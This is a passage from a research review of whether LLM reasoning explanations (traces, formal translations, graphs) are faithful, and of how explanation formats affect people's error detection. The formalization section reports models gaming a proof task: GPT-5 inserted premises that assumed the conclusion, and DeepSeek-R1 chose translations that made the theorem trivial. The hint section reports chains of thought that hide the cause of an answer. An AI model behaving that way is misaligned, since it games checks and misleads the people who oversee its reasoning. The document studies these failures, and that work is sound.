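The argument from construction is that if a system has only the explanation to go on when it answers, the explanation must have produced the answer. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, built an early system on this principle. It used several copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each trained for one job:

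1. A selection model reads the question and the available facts, then picks some of the facts. It can output only their labels, such as "sent 3", which keeps it from inventing facts.
2. An inference model receives the selected facts, but not the question, and writes a conclusion. The system adds this conclusion to the available facts.
3. A third model reads the question and the conclusion and decides whether they are enough for an answer. If not, the system returns to step 1.
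4. If they are, the third model receives the conclusion and the answer choices, without the question, and picks the closest choice.

For the suit of armor, the system could select "a suit of armor is made of steel" and "steel is a kind of metal", conclude that the armor is made of metal, and combine this with the fact that metals conduct electricity.

The argument assumes that the answer has no other source. Creswell and Shanahan tested this by supplying facts that belonged to a different question. Their system's accuracy fell from 72 to 9 percent, while two models that wrote a proof and then an answer still scored 30 and 23 percent. The comparison favors their system because it could decline to answer, while the other two had to pick one of four choices, and guessing would score 25 percent.

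A second test used logic problems with the facts removed, leaving only the rules. The system answered 29.5 percent correctly and declined to answer 69.7 percent, so nearly all the answers it gave were right even though the facts needed to derive them were missing. Creswell and Shanahan point out that competing models can infer answers from the rules in this collection, and their own system apparently did so too.

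Creswell and Shanahan also want each conclusion to follow from the selected facts, but they cannot guarantee this because a language model writes the conclusion. Whether the conclusion follows affects the quality of the reasoning but not its faithfulness as defined here. If the inference model draws an absurd conclusion and the system bases its answer on it, the trace still accurately shows what went wrong. Creswell and Shanahan combine the two properties, calling reasoning faithful when the computation mirrors logical validity.

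The weakest assumption is that the trace shows everything that determined the answer. It lists the selected facts but not why the selection model, whose input included the question, chose them. The model might choose facts about metal because armor is made of metal, or because questions containing "conduct" usually went with such facts in training. The trace for the armor question would look the same either way. If the question were about a wooden spoon, a model that relied on the word "conduct" would select irrelevant facts about metal, and a reader could see the mistake. The trace also leaves out the alternatives that the system discarded during its search.

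### Why the formulas say what they say

Systems such as Logic-LM and LINC have a more reliable last stage, because the solver's answer certainly comes from the formulas. But the language model that writes the formulas receives the whole problem, including the statement to be proved, so it could produce a translation that leads to the answer it was already likely to give.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this behavior in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model translated 303 logic problems and wrote proofs for Lean. When a model did both at once, the researchers found no systematic cheating. Even when told which answer to prove, the model usually reported failure if it could not find an honest proof.

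The results changed when the model had to translate first and then write a proof without altering the translation. GPT-5 added its own premises in 107 of 909 attempts. A language model classified 105 of these cases and judged that 59 assumed the conclusion. Such additions are easy to catch by comparing the two versions of the translation.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered its translation, but some of its translations were wrong from the start. In one problem, it translated a premise about winning at a place as one about winning at an event, despite writing in its reasoning text that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". In another, from the experiment in which the model did both jobs at once, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. It concluded in its reasoning text that the answer was uncertain, but answered "true", when the correct answer was "false". A user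 who saw only the formulas and the proof would know exactly how Lean reached its result but not why the model chose those formulas.

Legal text leaves even more room for such choices. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that translations of contract clauses could add assumptions with no basis in the text, and instructions to state assumptions did not solve the problem.

A system that uses a solver can also give answers that don't come from it. Canoğlu and Qara's prover cannot overrule a "true" or "false" from the model, and it changed only 6.9 percent of the answers on FOLIO and 19.4 percent on ProverQA. The proof produced those changed answers. When the model had already answered "true" or "false", the proof tree was only text that the model wrote along with its answer.

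### Planted hints

Experimenters can plant a hint to test whether an explanation leaves out a cause of the model's answer. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a line such as "Hint: B". If the model answers B only when the hint is present, the hint caused that answer, and a chain of thought that argues for B without mentioning the hint has left out that cause. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found such omissions in reasoning models in 2025.

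An explanation that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete, but the reasons it does give may also have influenced the answer. If the model does mention the hint, the test still doesn't show whether the rest of the explanation is faithful. Someone also has to decide what counts as mentioning the hint. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) left hint tests out of their comparison of faithfulness metrics in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* because the results are sensitive to that decision.

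Li and colleagues tried to solve this problem through training. They added hints to exam questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B answered with and without them. Then they trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. The prediction has a fixed form that resembles an omission rule for one piece of the input, and it can be checked against the answer Qwen3-8B gave without the hint.

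| Model describing Qwen3-8B | Entire prediction correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer would change in about half of them. They attribute the trained copy's advantage over Llama partly to privileged access to its own internal processes. Some of the advantage may arise simply because a copy of Qwen tends to answer questions the way Qwen does, which helps it predict Qwen's answers.

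The training changed only the copy, so one model was describing another, nearly identical one. The experiment covered only answers that Qwen gave immediately, so it does not show that such training would make a long chain of thought faithful. Li and colleagues recommend checking these self-descriptions with other methods when the stakes are high.

### Editing a structured trace

Another test is to change a step of the explanation and see whether the model's answer changes to match. In free prose, it is often unclear what the new answer should be, but a structured trace can make it clear. For example, if a model grades a chemistry answer by marking a list of weighted items true or false, changing one item changes the total by a known amount.

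Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this test on twelve open models. They replaced correct parts of a trace with wrong ones and wrong parts with correct ones, kept the original question, and asked for a new answer. The table shows averages across the twelve models. An answer counts as a match if the trace implies it, whether or not it is correct.

| Task | Structure | Match before the edit | Match after the edit | Match both times |
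|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True/false items with weights | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements about a table | A database query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Values of variables at each step | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasize the drop from the first percentage column to the last, but some of that drop is unavoidable because matching twice is harder than matching once. The column for matches after the edit gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, the models followed an edited grading list almost as often as their own, and they followed edited database queries more often than their own. The decline is clearer for checking claims and predicting program output.

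The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the sharpest decline. Its predictions of program output matched its own traces 74 percent of the time but matched the edited traces 17 percent. Because the program was still in the prompt, a capable model could ignore the trace and work out the answer from the code. Agreement between a trace and an answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer came from the trace.

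Keeping the original answer may also have been sensible, because the standard prompt did not warn that someone might alter the trace, so an edit made the prompt inconsistent. But telling models to trust the trace above everything else had mixed effects. For Qwen3-8B, this instruction raised the share of answers that matched both times from 52 to 63 percent on grading but lowered it from 31 to 21 percent on checking claims.

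Training the same model to follow edits raised the grading figure to 73 percent. On claim checking, the training raised agreement with the model's own traces from 72 to 93 percent. But the share that matched both times stayed about the same (31 percent before training, 29 after), so the model became more consistent without depending more on what it wrote.

The most effective change was to have the model pass its trace to a program that calculated the answer. The difference between matching once and matching twice then usually fell below 3 points. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from the model's difficulty with the calculation. Because the program computes the answer from the trace, edits to the trace now affect the answer, but this does not show that the model relied on its traces when it answered by itself.

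These experiments used open models and turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode, so the figures may not hold for stronger reasoning models.

Tests on graphs are less direct. In ExplaGraphs, for example, edge importance depends on a separate scoring model. *ARGORA* (2026) describes a system that uses fixed equations to calculate a result from a graph of arguments. Deleting an edge and recalculating shows exactly how much that edge contributed to the result, but not why a language model produced those arguments.

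### Graphs parsed from a chain of thought

Some researchers turn a chain of thought into a graph after the model has written it. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) did this for models solving logic puzzles such as Sudoku. GPT-5.2 extracted individual claims from the text, and GPT-5 mini identified which earlier claims supported each one. Software then checked the claims against the puzzle.

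The resulting graphs can show where the first error occurred or how much of the text contributed to the solution. But each graph is computed from the text, so it can't be a better record of the model's reasoning than the text is. If the model followed a hint without mentioning it, the graph has no node for the hint. The graph can also contain steps that didn't produce the answer. For example, if the model answered "yes" because of the word "conduct" and then wrote about metal, the graph still links armor to metal and metal to electricity.

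Parsing can also introduce errors. Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 inferences in their graphs and found 75.5 percent entirely correct, counting even one missing premise as an error. If errors were independent, a chain of four inferences would be entirely correct about a third of the time. When the text skips a premise, the method inserts a placeholder, which makes the argument easier to inspect but is not evidence that the model used the premise.

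Unlike the arrows in an attribution graph, those in a parsed graph mean only that one written claim appears to support another.

### Comparing the text with the model's circuits

Shen and colleagues use both kinds of information to look for unfaithful chains of thought. Their method selects a few words from each sentence, because tracing every word of a long text would take too much computation. It favors words where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed. It then traces an attribution graph for the selected words and compresses each sentence's graph into a list of numbers.

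A second list for each sentence comes from the model's internal state as it processes the words. The method connects the sentences into two graphs, one for each kind of list, and finds the matching between them that minimizes this distance:

distance = α × difference in connections + (1 − α) × difference in content

The setting α determines how much the connections count. A chain of thought is classified as unfaithful if the distance exceeds a threshold.

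The method correctly classified 69 to 78 percent of the reasoning chains across four collections generated by Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points without the component that compresses the attribution graphs, so the circuits seem to contribute useful information.

"Correctly", however, means in agreement with human labels. The annotators read the text without seeing the model's computation, and looked for signs such as an argument that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. Training also used these labels, pushing the two graphs apart for chains that people had called unfaithful. A high score therefore shows that circuits help predict which chains people will judge unfaithful, but not that those chains misdescribe the computation.

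Tests that edit or shorten the reasoning often disagreed with the same labels, with accuracy ranging from 35 to 72 percent. The tests may be poor, or people may not be able to reliably identify unfaithful reasoning by reading it.

### Do faithfulness metrics agree?

Faithfulness metrics also often disagree with each other. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two of them on explanations that four language models wrote for ECQA, a dataset of commonsense questions. On average, the metrics gave opposite results for 48 percent of the explanations, close to the 50 percent expected from two coin flips.

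*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports much better agreement, with correlations of at least 0.67 between any two of its three metrics. But all three metrics score the same interventions, so they could agree closely even if a different intervention would have led to a different conclusion.

Sun and colleagues trained three small models to do better on one faithfulness metric at a time and then measured the others. For four of the metrics, they changed the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols, or paraphrasing it. If the chain of thought is faithful, the first three changes should affect the answer and the paraphrase should not. For another metric, they made the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checked whether its answer changed.

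Training on one of the text-editing metrics improved another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, a collection of logic questions. If the training had only random effects, about 36 cases would improve on each dataset. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrase score worse in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because it taught the models to react to any change in the text. Training on the unlearning metric improved other metrics more reliably, with gains in 47 of 55 cases on the metrics that don't alter the model's knowledge.

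Sun and colleagues treat all these metrics as proxies and do not claim that any of them is valid. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares its own metrics with an expected ranking of two models, based on what the models had verbalized. The difference between the models was statistically significant on every metric, but one metric reversed the expected ranking.

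## What user studies show about understanding and error detection

An explanation's faithfulness doesn't determine whether it helps readers. User studies measure this help in different ways, including comprehension (whether readers can tell what the explanation claims), error detection (whether they notice that an answer or a step is wrong), and preference (whether they like the format). Another measure, trust calibration, depends on whether readers accept right answers as well as whether they notice wrong ones. The same format can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

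### Early studies of rules and QED

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the if-then rules from Anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted a classifier's output on new inputs with the help of rules, LIME's weights or no explanation. Their predictions were more precise and took less effort with rules than in the other two conditions.

Precision here meant people's accuracy on the inputs they think they can predict, and coverage meant how often they think so, as Ribeiro and colleagues had defined them in an earlier paper. Someone who predicts 10 of 20 outputs and gets 9 right is therefore more precise than someone who predicts all 20 and gets 15 right, despite making fewer correct predictions. Knowing when not to predict is still useful, and a rule makes this easier than a list of weights does.

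*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) required trained undergraduates to predict every model output. The study used film reviews and tables of personal records, and it compared five kinds of explanation, including Anchors rules and LIME's weights. In one test, participants predicted the output for a new input. In the other, they saw an input with its output and explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version. Only two methods clearly helped: LIME on the tables, and a method based on similar examples in the test with altered inputs. Anchors rules did not reliably help. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

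In the QED study, Lamm and colleagues tested error detection by asking 354 untrained raters whether the answers to a series of questions were correct. Each question came with a Wikipedia passage and a highlighted answer. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw which sentence supposedly contained the answer, and a third saw that sentence and the matched phrases of a QED explanation. Half of the 100 answers were wrong, and the raters knew that the system was wrong about half the time.

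| Information shown | Raters | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 121 | 90.4% | 44.6% |
| Answer and sentence | 117 | 92.4% | 47.1% |
| QED explanation | 116 | 90.6% | 49.7% |

The 44.6 percent follows from the first group's overall accuracy of 67.5 percent. With QED, raters rejected about five more wrong answers in every hundred, though they still accepted half of all wrong answers. Highlighting the sentence alone produced half of the gain. In a regression that accounted for differences among raters and questions, Lamm and colleagues confirmed the improvement on wrong answers but also found a significant drop in accuracy on right ones, which the averages in the table don't show. Some of the gain may therefore reflect greater suspicion rather than better judgment.

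Lamm and colleagues made the explanations by hand to imitate a system that reasons in QED's steps, and told the raters that the system had used the highlighted phrases. The explanations did not come from the system that had chosen the answers.

### Steps, programs and graphs for checking arithmetic

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 American undergraduates check solutions to grade-school math problems. Each student used one of four formats:

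- **Plain text:** an ordinary chain of thought in paragraphs.
- **Interactive steps:** the same text, one step at a time, with buttons to move forward and back.
- **Interactive program:** lines of simplified code, with a panel that lists the current value of each variable.
- **Interactive graph:** quantities as nodes, joined by the operations that turn one into another, with some text underneath.

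One problem describes a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long, and asks for its area in square feet. A correct solution converts 60 inches to 5 feet and 120 inches to 10 feet, then multiplies to get 50. A faulty solution might convert 60 inches to 6 feet. In a paragraph, the reader has to find that conversion among the other sentences, while the graph shows it as a link between the width in inches and the width in feet.

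Each student saw ten solutions of four to seven steps. One was correct, and each of the others contained a different kind of error, such as a missing step, a wrong operation or a bad unit conversion. Students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
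| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive format beat plain text on both accuracy measures, and the differences were statistically significant. The interactive formats did not differ significantly in verdict accuracy, so the study doesn't establish that a graph works better than a list of steps. No two formats differed significantly in time.

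The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90 percent, better than any group. One correct solution per student is also too few to show reliably whether the interactive formats made students reject good solutions. Identifying the faulty step is stronger evidence, because a guess would usually miss it. The statistics also need some caution because the paper reports the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004), which is probably a copying error.

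The other formats differed from plain text in more than structure. The interactive versions also kept the problem on screen beside the solution, summarized the important quantities and gave each variable its own color. Any of these features could have helped a student notice a bad conversion.

Students rated the graph highest for understanding a solution and finding errors, but they found the program most engaging and most often chose the interactive steps for studying math in the future.

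Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the four displays, but the faulty solutions came from an existing collection in which researchers had planted the errors. The displays therefore don't show how a model went wrong while solving a problem. The problems were also easy enough that undergraduates could have worked out many of the answers themselves.

### Following a disagreement among twelve attempts

The user study in *Reasoning Consensus* tested comprehension. The paper's system collects 12 attempts at a question from four language models, and another model turns each attempt into a graph. The system then merges equivalent steps and counts how many attempts contain each one. The reader sees the best-supported reasoning for the majority and minority answers side by side.

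One question is whether Alice counts as Bob's relative under a tax law that covers a child of the taxpayer's brother or sister. Eight attempts wrongly treated Alice as the taxpayer and answered "no". The other four correctly identified her as the daughter of Bob's brother. A vote tally would show only that "no" won eight to four, while the graph shows the step where the two groups' reasoning diverged.

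Eighteen graduate students each worked through six questions from tax law, medicine and short stories, for 108 trials. They saw two questions as graphs, two as the full text of all 12 attempts with a vote tally, and two as a transcript of a debate among four models. For each question, they had to identify the main point behind the majority answer and the step where the attempts diverged. The people who wrote the answer key had not seen the graphs, so the key didn't favor that format.

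| Format | Correct answers | Median time | Median effort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 82% | 3.4 minutes | 2.5 |
| Twelve attempts and vote tally | 82% | 5.1 minutes | 4 |
| Debate transcript | 79% | 4.4 minutes | 3 |

The graph took significantly less effort than the 12 attempts, but the difference in time was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Fourteen of the 18 students preferred the graph for future use.

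Much of the saving in effort probably came from the graph display being shorter. It left out the original text, so readers had two short lines of reasoning to follow instead of 12 complete arguments. A written summary of the same steps might have saved as much effort, but the study did not include one.

The majority answer was wrong for half of the questions, but the students didn't have to judge it, so the results don't show whether the graphs help people catch errors. The count beside each step could even make an error more convincing, because a reader could easily take agreement among attempts as a sign that the step is right. In one medical case, six attempts called a birth defect an omphalocele, although the conclusion named a different defect, gastroschisis.

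These graphs also don't perfectly record what the models wrote. When the students compared a sample of 30 extracted steps with the original text, they rated the step as fully supported in 64 percent of their judgments and partly supported in 32 percent.

### Graphs for verbal and visual puzzles

In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed only the format of the explanations. GPT-5.4 built an argument map for each puzzle, with links that marked support or objection. The text version presented the same information from the map under headings and in bullet points.

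Each of the 204 participants used one explanation format on one kind of puzzle. A typical verbal puzzle lists what someone did at different hours of the day, and the solver works out when that person could have gone to the park. A visual puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one piece missing. For each of 15 puzzles, participants gave an answer, read the explanation, and then kept or changed their answer. In five of the puzzles, the explanation supported a wrong answer.

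The table shows how results with the graph differed from results with text, in percentage points. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences. The other three figures are approximations derived from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Outcome | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong explanation | −14.4* | +11 |
| Found the right answer despite a wrong explanation | +12.7* | −23.3* |
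| Rejected a right explanation | +3 | +18.6* |
| Accepted or rejected the explanation correctly, all puzzles | +3 | −16.5* |

On hard verbal puzzles, graph readers followed wrong explanations about 20 percentage points less often than text readers did, but there was no such benefit on easy puzzles. Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as better trust calibration. However, two thirds of the explanations were right, and the graph gave no advantage on those, so the overall share of correct decisions barely rose.

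On visual puzzles, the graph made participants' decisions worse at both levels of difficulty. Wang and colleagues suggest that it created a false sense of understanding and made flawed reasoning more credible. This fits the fact that participants spent 28 seconds per puzzle with the graph and 37 with text. But their account doesn't explain why graph readers also rejected many more of the correct explanations. They may have found it harder to tell whether an explanation matched the picture.

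Participants' ratings showed the opposite pattern. On verbal puzzles, people who used the graph were less satisfied, found it less usable and felt they had learned less than people who read text. On visual puzzles, graph users were more satisfied and more engaged, and rated the explanations more helpful. Graph users found the task more demanding on both kinds of puzzle.

Ratings on verbal puzzles may have been low partly because the graph made errors more obvious. "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic," one participant complained. A third of the explanations were wrong, and participants who noticed this had good reason to be dissatisfied.

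The benefit also depended on how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, as measured by a short questionnaire. On verbal puzzles, high scorers followed wrong explanations about 20 points less often with the graph, while low scorers showed no reliable difference. But across both kinds of puzzle, the graph made high scorers more likely to reject right explanations.

Wang and colleagues first chose an answer, right or wrong, and then had GPT-5.4 write an explanation supporting it. As in the QED study, the explanations therefore did not show how a model had reached an answer.

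### Why the results differ

The type of error explains part of the conflict. Before the experiment, two people inspected 60 explanations that GPT-5.4 had written for wrong answers. In half of them, it drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, most often on verbal puzzles. In 43 percent, it used false or invented evidence, especially on visual puzzles.

A graph can help readers spot a bad inference because it puts the premises next to the conclusion. A reader could similarly find many of the errors planted in Zhou and colleagues' arithmetic solutions by comparing one step with the next. But a reader can find a false claim about a shape only by looking at the picture. Wang and colleagues' graph described the shapes in words, away from the picture, and participants asked for highlights on the picture itself. Wang and colleagues limit their negative finding to this kind of graph.

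The results also depend on what the graph is compared with. Zhou and colleagues compared their graph with plain paragraphs, and *Reasoning Consensus* compared its graph with 12 full chains of thought. Both baselines are easy to improve on. Wang and colleagues' text was harder to beat because it had the same content as the graph and a clear layout. The difference in baselines could also explain why graphs reduced effort in *Reasoning Consensus*, where they replaced a lot of reading, but increased it in Wang and colleagues' study, where they presented the same information in a less familiar form.

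The effects of interactivity are hard to separate from those of structure. Zhou and colleagues' step list and graph both let students move through a solution at their own pace, and students reached similar verdicts with each. This suggests that controls, colors and layout may have contributed as much as the graph did. Testing this would require a static graph and plain text with the same colors and problem summary.

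Some studies also report trust without measuring calibration. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) presents a chain of thought as a graph in which users can delete a faulty step or add one of their own. The paper reports that users' trust rose and that the accuracy of final answers improved by up to 24 percentage points. Part of the accuracy gain came from users correcting the reasoning themselves.

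### How much to put in a graph

Before designing their interface, Wang and colleagues showed ten people early graphs in which every node contained a full sentence. All ten used language models daily, and most were researchers or graduate students. They read a written explanation and a graph for each of two commonsense questions, then sketched the graph they would have liked.

Full sentences defeated the purpose of the graph. Participants felt that they were "reading the text again" while also having to follow lines between boxes, and some preferred ordinary text once a graph became crowded. They also had to drag the display around when graphs were large. One participant suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five nodes each, or 9 to 20 nodes in total. The longest explanation in the original WorldTree corpus has 21 full sentences, which would exceed that limit.

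Participants wanted a graph to follow the way they would choose an answer themselves, by ruling out bad options and comparing the rest. Some couldn't tell what the lines meant and asked for colors or symbols to separate reasons for an answer from reasons against it.

The final interface reduced most nodes to a short triple, such as "5am–6am / walking toward / Statue of Liberty". Readers could hover over a node to see the full sentence, and could hide or expand whole branches. Participants in the main experiment rated hiding and expanding as the most helpful feature, at 5.66 out of 7. These ratings are weak evidence about accuracy, because the experiment did not test the features separately. About one in six people who used the graph on verbal puzzles still complained about complicated branches.

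A node can also contain too little information. In their tests of how well GPT-5 mini predicts other models' answers, Hong and Roth also used fixed templates that named the most influential part of a passage. Naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, while naming only the most influential word changed it by about one point at most. Because a model made these predictions, the result concerns how much information a part contains, not how quickly a person can scan it. It still supports keeping the full sentence available behind a short label, especially since a triple may omit a condition that the reader needs to find a mistake.

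### Catching a wrong answer is not evidence of faithfulness

The explanations in the QED, arithmetic and puzzle studies were handmade, deliberately damaged or written for an answer chosen in advance. All three kinds helped people catch errors in at least some conditions, although none described how a model had reached its answer. Better error detection therefore can't be evidence that an explanation is faithful.

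An explanation can help in this way because it makes claims that a reader can check against a passage, a picture or general knowledge. Suppose the model that answers "yes" to every question containing "conduct" is asked about a wooden spoon. It answers "yes" and produces this graph:

wooden spoon → made of → metal → conducts → electricity

Most readers would immediately reject the first link and therefore the answer. The graph has helped them, but the model never used the idea that the spoon is metal. A developer who took the graph literally might try to teach the model what spoons are made of, but the model would still answer "yes" to every question about conducting.

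A faithful explanation can be of little help in checking an answer. An attribution graph may describe part of a model's computation well, but it is slow to read even with training. Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right would probably do better with a short list of facts to check.

The Anchors study comes closer to testing knowledge of the model, because the students had to predict what the classifier would do. But they could succeed by learning a pattern in its outputs, without learning how the classifier produced them.

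Error detection also depends on explanations for wrong answers having visible flaws. Wang and colleagues' inspectors recorded flaws in these explanations that were nearly all absent from explanations for right answers, and the researchers chose the wrong-answer explanations in their experiment to represent those flaws. If a model could argue for a wrong answer without an obvious gap or false premise, readers would have much less to catch, however clearly the graph displayed the argument.
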